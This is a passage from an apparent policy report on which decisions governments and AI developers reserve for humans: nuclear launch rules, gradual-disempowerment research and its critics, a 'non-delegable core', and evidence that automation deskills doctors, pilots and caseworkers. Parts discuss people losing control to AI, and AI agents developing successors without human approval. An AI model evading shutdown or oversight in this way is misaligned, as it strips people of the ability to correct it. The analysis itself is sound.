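| Deciding to use nuclear weapons (US and China, 2024) | Humans, not further specified | No, a joint statement | No outside check |
| Carrying out a US nuclear order (defence act for 2025) | The president decides and people must act to execute | A statute, but only a statement of policy | Mainly congressional scrutiny |
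| Overseeing nuclear command systems (UN, 2025) | Humans control and oversee the whole system | No | States may report voluntarily |
| Deciding court cases (China, 2022) | Judges | Judicial policy for the courts | Superior courts and court managers |
| Running critical infrastructure (Montana, 2025) | The operator, which may use AI | Yes, but only a duty to write a risk policy | No inspection scheme in the act |
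| Stopping algorithmic trading (EU, since 2018) | The trading firm | Yes | Annual self-assessment, internal audit and regulators |

### Are these decisions rare, grave and cheap to keep?

One explanation for this pattern is that governments reserve a decision for humans when it is rare and grave and when they lose little by not automating it. The decision to use nuclear weapons fits this explanation well. No state has used them in war since 1945, a mistake could kill millions, and a leader who insists on deciding personally gives up almost nothing in peacetime.

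Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch has some military disadvantage. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the country's leaders. Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic, which would have removed the risk that nobody was left to give the order, but they chose to leave the last step to a few duty officers in a bunker. They evidently saw a military use for automation, so their choice suggests that a decision can be grave enough to keep for humans despite some disadvantage.

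Decisions to use conventional weapons are also grave, but much more frequent. Keating recounts that on the first day of the war with Iran, the US military struck 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds, with the help of an AI-enabled command system called Maven. Keating also cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked people to bomb, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

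Keeping a decision for humans can be practical even when it comes up often. If an officer spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 21 officers one eight-hour shift. A superpower can find that many officers, but it may be unwilling to accept the delay, since a target can move in ten minutes and an operator can't authorize a strike by a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed.

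States have made much less progress on these weapons. In November 2026, a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries have a lot to gain from automation, as the explanation predicts.

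The comparison isn't entirely fair. The Geneva talks work by consensus among 128 countries, so a single government can block an agreement that most of the others want. The nuclear promises needed only the consent of the states making them, and they aren't binding. Russia or the United States might have agreed to an unverifiable sentence about human control of drones if asked for nothing more, and Trump's understanding with Xi comes close to that. The lack of verification could therefore explain the nuclear promises about as well as the rarity of nuclear decisions does.

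Courts don't fit the explanation as first stated, since 45 million cases a year aren't rare. But China's rule reserving decisions for judges adds little burden in practice, because judges can comply while software does much of the preparation. The EU's requirement that two people check biometric matches takes staff time, and lawmakers allowed exceptions for the authorities that might use it most.

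Trading fits the explanation if we count only the rare emergency stops and ignore the millions of orders. This is somewhat risky, because almost any function contains a rare act that someone could single out afterwards. The explanation is more useful if it makes predictions. For the hypothetical benefits agency, it predicts that a government will readily reserve the choice of a threshold for "serious hardship", which might take officials a few weeks once every few years, but will resist having people assess every application from scratch, which would take many more caseworkers.

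Montana's example suggests that the burden of reserving a decision for humans is a better guide to whether a state will do so than how rare the decision is. Switching off an AI that controls a power station would be a rare and grave decision, yet Montana dropped the requirement to be able to do it. A trading firm can cancel its orders and stop trading for an afternoon because other firms keep the market going, but a town still needs electricity and water while the operator repairs its software. Being able to switch off the AI there is therefore useful only if people can take over its work.

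## What has gradual-disempowerment research proposed?

The nuclear promises guard against a single catastrophic decision by a machine. Research on gradual disempowerment concerns a slower danger, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, even though no single handover to AI does much harm and no AI system seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made this argument in a paper circulated in January 2025 and later presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They think the loss could become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

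### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts with why governments and companies serve people. One reason is that people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers with wages to spend. Even a dictator who can't lose an election has to worry about strikes, tax evasion and desertion.

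AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the dependence, even if nobody intends it to. A company that keeps people in jobs a machine does better will lose business to one that doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues describe this pressure inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human. Cutting that wait in half would make a 100-minute session about 1.7 times as fast, and cutting the rest would triple the speed again, so a company gains most by removing the last human from a process.

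Kulveit and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in the economy, culture and the state. When wages make up a smaller share of income, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, ideas can spread that would once have died out because they harmed the people who held them. A state that can tax, police and administer without its citizens' help has less reason to listen to them.

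Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to repair. A parliament might try to protect wages by law, but the companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuading voters. If AI also shapes much of what voters hear, they may not want the law. This is why Kulveit and colleagues don't expect politics to simply correct what happens in the economy.

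People could lose influence well before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working alone will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it. The coin-flip trial described earlier was a small example. An AI agent's assigned preferences predicted most of the analysts' recommendations, but counting human employees would not have revealed this because all fifty analysts did the job themselves.

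Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour to one funded by oil. An oil-funded government has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and many give their citizens little say. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits could be in the same position.

The comparison with oil states supports the argument only up to a point. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so this kind of revenue doesn't always destroy institutions that already work. But the danger may also be greater than the comparison suggests. Even the richest oil states need human police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a state that had automated its police would need its citizens less than any oil state ever has.

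### Six proposals and their gaps

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. In the sixth section of their paper, they suggest directions for policy and research. These suggestions differ a lot in how much they would reserve for human decision-makers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that regulators mandate human oversight of critical decisions. This would reserve the supervision of those decisions for humans, but not necessarily the decisions themselves. The paper doesn't specify which decisions are critical or what the overseer must do, so the hypothetical benefits agency, whose caseworkers have 4.8 minutes per decision, might already comply.

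Limits on AI autonomy in specific domains would come closer to reserving functions for people, but the paper doesn't list the domains or specify what "autonomy" would mean in practice. A regulator could forbid a system from spending more than a fixed sum without approval, acting on its own initiative, or settling cases at all. These rules would leave people with very different amounts of work. The EESC did name eight fields in 2021, but it didn't specify which decisions within them it meant.

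Another proposal is to restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. This would reserve ownership for people, but people can own things without controlling them. For example, a human can own a company that owns a warehouse while an AI makes every decision about the warehouse. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who is sceptical of the overall argument, doesn't see why competition would push AI systems towards owning capital, since a human owner can compete just as well by letting an AI invest the money without oversight. If he is right, a ban on AI ownership would not address the most likely case, in which humans own the capital and AI systems control it.

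Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing revenue generated by AI and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The subsidy alone wouldn't reserve any work for humans, because an employer could turn it down and keep using AI. The tax also requires a definition of AI revenue. If a bank uses AI for half of its work, it isn't obvious how much of its revenue the AI generated.

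More seriously, the tax could make the state resemble an oil state. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has a strong interest in keeping them happy. A partial remedy would be to pay the revenue directly to citizens and fund the government by taxing them. Alaska does the first part, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Under the full proposal, politicians would have to ask voters for money again, though that money would still come from AI companies rather than from the voters' own work.

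The requirement that laws remain understandable to humans protects a different kind of authority, the setting of goals and rules. Legislators can hardly be in command of a statute that only a machine can understand. But Kulveit and colleagues don't specify who must be able to understand the law, and a text that a specialist can understand in a week may be useless to someone applying for benefits. Plenty of tax law already fails any strict version of the requirement. A government could make the requirement more precise by testing whether a group of ordinary officials can predict how a bill would apply to sample cases.

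The last proposal, which goes in almost the opposite direction, is to give people AI delegates that argue and negotiate for them faster than they could themselves. Citizens would keep the right to choose their own aims but hand over much of the work of pursuing them. The proposal leaves open who would build the delegates and what a delegate should do when its user wants incompatible things, such as lower taxes and better hospitals. It is also unclear how users would find out that their delegates had made a bad deal. Davidson likes this idea too, and thinks many problems of political oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

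Kulveit and colleagues propose something like reserved functions, but they expect such limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. They don't expect the limits to last long if AI does the work much better than humans, partly because people will have reasons to get around them and places without them may pull ahead. They put more hope in research, including ways to measure human influence, and in making people better able to steer their institutions.

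### Would people just let it happen?

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the gradual-disempowerment argument one of the smarter ones its author had seen, but asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" It argued that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. The post saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and considered systems in China and America especially unlikely to do so. It expected cheap copies of powerful models, widespread human ownership, and lasting checks and balances.

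The point about collusion mostly does not apply, because ten thousand companies can each replace their clerks without coordinating, and the clerks will still lose their leverage. The question about control is better. No one was ever in charge of the economy or of culture, so describing people as losing control of them is misleading. But people have been able to cause trouble by withdrawing their work, money or obedience, and AI could take that ability away.

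In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out resistance, because it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Expectations can also change the outcome. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Workers who expect AI to make them powerless might similarly organise against it years before it could. Jedlička calls a rupture caused by such reactions a "social singularity", and thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from them as well as from advanced AI itself.

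This is a fair criticism of an account in which institutions drift steadily in one direction, but resistance may still fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unusual influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise. Strikes also work best while employers still need the strikers. If both Jedlička and Kulveit are partly right, the best time to pass laws reserving functions for humans is fairly early, while supporters of those laws still have something to withhold, such as their labour.

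Davidson draws the opposite conclusion from the slow pace. A sudden takeover by AI might leave no time to react, but a gradual loss of influence would give people years to study the problem and respond, with help from better AI. That is a good reason not to settle every detail now. It is a weaker reason to wait on functions that would be hard to take back, since a better understanding in ten years won't help much if the public has no leverage left.

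### Wouldn't aligned AI look after us?

Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. He argues that if the leaders of the main countries and AI companies had honest AI assistants, the assistants would warn them when they were about to lose control, and the leaders are few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

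He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects, and that it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* partly supports this view, noting that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people, so a known fault in an algorithm may be easier to fix than a judge's prejudice.

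Defenders of the argument reply by asking whose wishes the AI would be aligned with. A ministry's system might protect the ministry's procedures, budget and survival, in which case the minister would mostly sign what it produced. Or the system might serve the president personally, which would bring the country close to dictatorship. In both cases citizens would have little say, even though the AI was working properly.

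Gradual-disempowerment researchers also point out that formal power can outlast real power. The British tax authority still collects customs duties in the king's name, although he has no say in the rates and can't spend the money. But the kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and his son James II lost his throne in 1688. The example therefore doesn't show that people can lose power without noticing.

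Davidson replies that the people in charge would see the change coming and alter the AI's goals. This is plausible if they ask their assistants the right questions and want to hear the answers, but they may not. A leader told that her policy will win the next election but weaken her office in thirty years could well choose the policy anyway. Competition makes this worse, because an organisation that stops for a week of human deliberation may lose to one that doesn't.

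The objection is strong against the claim that *all* humans will lose power. It weakens the case for keeping functions in human hands much less, because Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence to a small group of capital owners, executives and officials. Someone whose benefits have stopped may care little whether that power went to a machine or to a small group of people.

However, it does affect how a reservation should be designed. A law that requires "a human" to decide does not protect against concentrated power if the same fifty people make all the decisions. Spreading the authority among many people would help more, as juries do with criminal verdicts. The same reasoning applies to Albania's tenders, because a hundred officials are much harder to capture than one system.

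### Living on dividends and votes

Davidson objects on economic grounds that people can own things without working. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, governments can take more than half of that income in tax and give it to people.

How much this helps depends on how much people and AI systems save, as well as on what they earn. Suppose AI systems could own assets and began with 1% of the world's wealth. All wealth earns 10% a year, and AI systems reinvest everything, but people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 4%. AI systems would then own half of all wealth after about 82 years. A 50% tax on their earnings would extend this to about 480 years, even if people spent all the revenue. The rates are invented, but they suggest that a tax, for as long as it is collected, could achieve much of what a ban on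 AI ownership would.

That last condition is the weak point, because property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Today a person who loses her savings can usually go back to work. If her labour were worth nothing, a government that cancelled her shares or payments would leave her with nothing. She would depend on the state's goodwill more than workers do now and have less to offer in return.

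She would still have a vote, and voters can have a lot of influence even if they don't work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them and are afraid to cut their pensions. This is probably the best everyday evidence against the claim that institutions serve only the people they need. But pensioners live among workers who fund those pensions and expect to receive their own one day. Nobody has seen what happens when almost the whole electorate does little paid work.

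*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines how votes might lose their value by about 2049. Public debate comes to look slow and inefficient, so officials bypass it and rely on AI. Institutions then get worse at exercising judgment, which makes bypassing them again seem more reasonable. Eventually people keep their voting rights and formal authority, but automated systems make the real choices, which amounts to de facto delegation across a whole country. The scenario is conjecture, though each step resembles something that overworked officials already do.

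### Is it make-work?

If AI could do nearly all office work better than people, requiring people to do it anyway would look like make-work. Davidson thinks it would very likely be bad to stop AI from replacing people once there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. He compares human decision-makers in that world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. Even Engin and colleagues, who want to reserve some decisions for humans permanently, think a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

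The best reply is that the rule is meant to preserve people's leverage, regardless of how it affects the quality of the work. But some kinds of participation preserve much more leverage than others. A clerk whose salary the government subsidises and whose work merely duplicates a machine's has no power, because if she goes on strike, nothing stops and the government saves her wages. Her job still gives her an income and something to do, which may be worth having.

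A judge is in a different position if an eviction is legally invalid without a judge's order. She can stop an eviction by refusing to sign, however well a machine could have decided the case, because her leverage comes from the law rather than from her skill. The make-work objection is therefore strong against general subsidies for human participation, but much weaker against a rule that makes certain acts invalid without a person.

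This kind of leverage has risks. If the law required a caseworker to approve every benefit payment, a strike by the agency's fifty caseworkers would leave a million applicants without money. A government could reduce that risk by requiring a person only for acts that harm the applicant, such as refusing a claim or reclaiming a payment. Payments would then continue during a strike, while refusals would stop. But a government could still replace fifty uncooperative caseworkers much more easily than fifty thousand.

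### The non-delegable core

Since 2025, researchers have tried to specify which decisions should stay with humans. The most developed attempt is the "non-delegable core" that Engin and colleagues described in a July 2026 paper on digital statecraft, their term for governing digital systems well and using them to govern well. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance.

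Their reason is accountability, which doesn't depend on whether institutions need human labour, so they propose a permanent rule, whereas Kulveit and colleagues offer a stopgap. They argue that however capable AI becomes, a person has to be present in the act of deciding, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not sufficient.

Gradual-disempowerment research also explains why ordinary review is likely to weaken over time. As a system improves, second-guessing it makes less sense, so the pressure to defer to it grows. If a human is there only to catch mistakes, the reason for having one disappears as the mistakes do. A human who must answer for the decision still has a role, although she may be tempted to spend less and less time on it.

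Engin and colleagues reject using a second AI to check the first because this lengthens the chain of responsibility without reaching a person. They are right about responsibility, but the second system may still catch errors, and a sensible agency would use one alongside a human decision-maker.

The criteria are more useful than the word "critical", but much about them is still open to dispute. For fundamental rights, the paper relies on existing constitutional and human-rights traditions, and on the idea that some violations can't be adequately remedied afterwards. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, since even a delayed payment causes a loss of time that can't be restored. The paper is also inconsistent about moral judgment. Its statement of the principle lists moral judgment alongside the other three criteria, but its conclusion says that the core does not apply where no fundamental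 right, coercive power or irreversible consequence is at stake. On that wording, a difficult moral judgment might not be enough by itself for the core to apply.

### The benefits agency and the four criteria

At the hypothetical benefits agency, this inconsistency could determine whether a person has to decide the hardship claims. Suppose again that 200,000 of the million applications depend on "serious hardship" and the other 800,000 only on last month's income. Judging hardship is a clear example of moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. If that criterion is enough on its own, a person must decide all 200,000 claims. If it isn't, somebody must also show that a wrong answer would violate a fundamental right or do irreversible harm, which is easy for a family facing eviction and harder for one that would have to delay buying a washing machine.

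The income claims need no moral judgment, but a wrongful refusal can still leave someone without a home. Engin and colleagues give a single welfare determination as a typical decision covered by their criteria, which suggests that they might reserve all one million applications for humans. At an hour each, that would take 625 caseworkers. But they leave room for a narrower, more practical reading that reserves only refusals, which can do lasting damage. Paying a claim takes nothing from the applicant, and the agency can usually correct an overpayment.

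The agency could therefore let the system approve income claims but leave every refusal to a caseworker. If 15% of the income claims fail, caseworkers would have to decide those 120,000 claims as well as the 200,000 hardship claims. The fifty caseworkers would have 15 minutes for each of the 320,000 decisions. Giving each decision an hour would take 200 caseworkers, four times the present staff but less than a third of the number needed for the whole caseload.

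Coercive power is the easiest criterion to apply here. Reclaiming an overpayment or fining someone for fraud uses the state's power against a person, so a human would have to make those decisions even if they were simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices, would have failed this test even if its arithmetic had been accurate.

The agency would also have to change how its caseworkers work. The system now recommends an outcome and a caseworker signs, which is the kind of after-the-fact review that Engin and colleagues consider insufficient. The system could instead pass on each claim it can't approve without a recommendation, so the caseworker has to form her own view. She would still know that the system hadn't approved the claim, and might take that as a hint. Mixing in some claims that the system would have approved would make the hint less reliable, but would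 add some work.

Having a person decide each refusal wouldn't reveal patterns across the caseload. For example, the system might pass twice as many claims from people with irregular wages to staff, making those people wait six weeks longer for their money, even if every individual decision was correct. Engin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for such patterns. For the agency, this would mean having a few people study the totals instead of spending their days deciding claims, and giving them the authority to order changes to the system.

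Who approves the system also matters. Many countries divide responsibility for public services between levels of government. If a national ministry builds the system but the constitution makes a regional government responsible for welfare, Engin and colleagues would require the region to authorize it. The ministry's approval would not be enough, even though the ministry is democratic and knows far more about the software. Muller left open the question of who the "we" is that decides whether to use AI, and this is one of the more definite answers.

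### What developers reserve

AI companies face a similar problem in their own research, and they have been less specific about which decisions they will reserve for people. People still set the direction of research and authorise the most consequential steps. Pistillo and colleagues define those steps as ones that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if mistaken, such as an expensive training run or a reduction in the oversight of AI agents. This definition resembles the criterion of irreversible consequences.

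People may not set the direction of AI research for much longer. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In one recent project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction. Companies expect that by 2027 or 2028, AI agents will be developing their own successors without human direction or approval.

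Pistillo and colleagues propose a minimum standard of transparency rather than a law that would reserve these decisions for humans. Companies would report to the government how much reviewing and deciding they have handed to AI. Policymakers would then at least know when a company had stopped making a decision itself, though the standard wouldn't oblige the company to continue making it.

A company could also write a code of conduct that requires its models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That would protect people's ability to stop a model, which is only part of human-in-command. It wouldn't reserve any particular function for people, so a government could still hand every hardship claim to a model that followed the code perfectly.

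Such a code could still make an existing reservation work better. If the agency's rules required a caseworker to decide hardship claims and no caseworker was available, a model that followed the code should leave the claims undecided, even if it had been told to clear the backlog by Friday.

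## Can people stay competent to use the authority kept for them?

A caseworker with the sole right to decide hardship claims needs to know how to decide them, and she may lose that ability if software does most of the agency's work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Later research on pilots largely supports this account, but the evidence about AI is still limited.

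### The tasks that automation leaves

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers don't know how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching the machine may no longer have the skill to do its job. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

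Watching a machine doesn't keep an operator in practice. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Officials at the hypothetical benefits agency may likewise sign decisions without noticing what they are signing.

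The loss of skill can take a generation to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have the same skills. A benefits agency that automated its decisions this year might therefore seem to have competent human oversight for a decade or more, until the caseworkers who used to decide claims retire.

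### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot these growths. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how well the doctors did without it.

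The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning some doctors to use AI, and the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding a "contested first signal", partly because the doctors' detection of advanced growths didn't significantly decline. However, the second group of patients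 included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up if nothing else had changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI, and 36.3% after. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than when they started.

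This trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once people stop using AI. If so, it matters whether a reservation covers all of a caseworker's decisions or only some. Caseworkers who decide hardship claims alone in the morning but approve the system's income decisions in the afternoon may continue to show the effect, like the Polish doctors. If their agency switched the system off altogether, they might recover fairly quickly, provided they had the skill to begin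 with.

### Pilots who lose track of where they are

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automatic systems in stages. The pilots could still read their instruments and steer reasonably well, even though most seldom practised without automation.

The pilots did much worse at the mental parts of flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the approach to the airport without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 trusted the readings until the stall warning went off. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors.

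The study tested only 16 volunteers, once each, so it can't prove that their skills had declined. But all of them reported considerable early training in the older navigation method, and none said they still practised it.

Skill at manual control may also fade without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The two groups could differ in other ways, but the result suggests that an agency shouldn't rely on years of service to keep its caseworkers competent.

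A proposal to reserve decisions for people shouldn't rely on their confidence in their own skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, yet performed all five test manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

Casework is much more like navigating than steering, since it consists of keeping track of a situation and noticing when something doesn't fit. If the pattern in Casner and colleagues' study holds for office work, caseworkers could lose the most important part of their skill first.

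### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Experiments with language models, most of them short, have found that people do worse after the help stops. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the second, better-controlled of two experiments on fractions, some participants could use a chatbot for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning. They got 71% of the last three problems right, compared with 77% for people who had never had the chatbot. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

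People's later scores seemed to depend on how they had used the chatbot. In the second fractions experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for hints.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, which is too little time for people to forget fractions. The results probably reflect missed practice and lost patience more than deskilling. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on their answers.

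An experiment on programmers is more relevant to new recruits. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 developers were mostly junior and that those with AI scored 17% lower on a test of what they had learned. Developers who had the AI write the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more. On average, the AI didn't save a significant amount of time. Anthropic, which published the trial, points out that people will need these skills to catch errors and oversee AI.

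Longer-term evidence is less rigorous. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have been changing in other ways.

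None of these people were officials deciding real claims. A caseworker has colleagues, training and a professional reason to care about the answer, all of which could protect her. She would also use the system for years instead of minutes.

### Keeping a skill that people rarely use

Armies have to prepare soldiers for tasks that, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out, they may never perform for real in their careers. Airlines, nuclear plants and electricity companies have similar problems and deal with them in different ways.

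Pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, usually at takeoff and landing, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants airlines to encourage more of it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that pilots sometimes fly a whole departure or arrival by hand, and that airlines help them regain their skill after an absence. It also recommends testing pilots with unexpected situations, because they can rehearse a familiar exercise and still handle other situations poorly. This advice isn't binding, but some manual training is compulsory. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists recent additions to the required training. One is flying without reliable airspeed readings, a failure that brought nearly all of Casner's pilots close to a stall.

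Practice in the air is cheap because the flight is going ahead anyway. The captain can also choose a quiet day with good weather. Simulator time costs more, but it lets pilots practise emergencies that nobody would create in a real aircraft.

Nuclear plants spend much more on keeping operators competent. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, licensed reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. To keep an active licence, they must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. American plants commonly employ five or six crews so that one can train while the others work, so perhaps a fifth or a sixth of operators' paid time goes to training rather than running the reactor.

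Ukraine's electricity companies could fall back on manual operation in 2015 mainly because they had never replaced it with automation. On 23 December, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Some of them had to keep working manually for months because the hackers had also damaged the control equipment. A more modern grid might have had neither the manual switches nor the crews to operate them.

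### What a reserved function would need

An agency must do more to preserve a skill when its staff rarely use the authority reserved for them. Caseworkers get constant practice as part of the job if they decide all 200,000 hardship claims themselves, but they may get none for years if the law reserves only the right to switch the system off.

Suppose the benefits agency decides a random 5% of its million applications without AI. At an hour each, those 50,000 applications would take 31 of the fifty caseworkers. The other 19 would have less than two minutes for each of the remaining 950,000 applications, down from 4.8. To keep the 4.8 minutes, the agency would need about 79 caseworkers, 29 more than it has.

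It would also make 1,500 more mistakes a year on the practice claims, at the error rates assumed earlier (5% for unaided caseworkers and 2% for the system). The agency could reduce that number by showing caseworkers the system's answer after they had committed to their own. They would disagree with it on about 3,400 claims, and if a colleague spent an hour on each, the agency would need about two more caseworkers. Caseworkers would also get feedback, and Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge doesn't develop without it.

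Deciding 5% of claims without AI may be more than the agency needs. The 79 caseworkers would each spend about 40% of their time on these claims, while the nuclear rule requires about 56 hours a quarter. If the agency also required 56 hours, it would decide about 1.3% of claims without AI and need eight extra caseworkers. Nobody knows whether 56 hours is right for casework, and the FAA advises airlines against setting quotas for manual flying without scientific support. The agency could start with 5% and reduce it if caseworkers continued to do well on tests.

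Those tests need claims with known answers, such as old ones that a panel has investigated thoroughly. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if somebody artificially makes it fail more often. Planting false recommendations in the ordinary workload to see who notices could therefore make caseworkers distrust the system, but giving them files without any recommendation avoids this. The claims should also vary a lot. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised instrument failures in their regular training did no better than the others, possibly because airlines practise the same few failures.

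Practice keeps caseworkers skilled, but it doesn't give the agency enough of them. Even 79 skilled caseworkers could decide only 126,400 applications a year by hand, about an eighth of the total, so the agency would need other people if it withdrew the system. They could be former caseworkers or staff from other offices who practise for a few weeks each year. The agency could also plan for a safe shutdown, in which it would continue existing payments and pay new applicants provisionally until it had caught up. It would need to rehearse this plan. A region with 2% of the caseload gets about 385 applications a week, so a dozen caseworkers could run it without the system for a week and find out which necessary forms and passwords no longer exist.

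The agency also has to keep hiring juniors. If caseworkers typically stay for twenty years and the agency stops recruiting, about half will have left after ten years. Recruits need easy claims to learn on, which are the ones an agency would most like to automate. The agency can provide them by giving people a random sample of claims instead of only the difficult ones.

Juniors probably don't have to avoid AI completely. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that a recruit would do better to ask the system to explain a rule than to have it draft her decision. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on their own use of AI made people rely on it less for answers and do better on later tests. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also had access to AI for months without clear harm to their unaided work.

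### When no amount of practice is enough

These measures assume that a well-trained person is good enough to be worth consulting. Suppose instead that the agency's system improves until it makes only 100 mistakes in a million applications, while even caseworkers in constant practice still get 5% wrong. Bainbridge foresaw this problem in 1983, arguing that if managers install a computer because human judgment isn't adequate and then ask a person to check its decisions, they have given that person "an impossible task".

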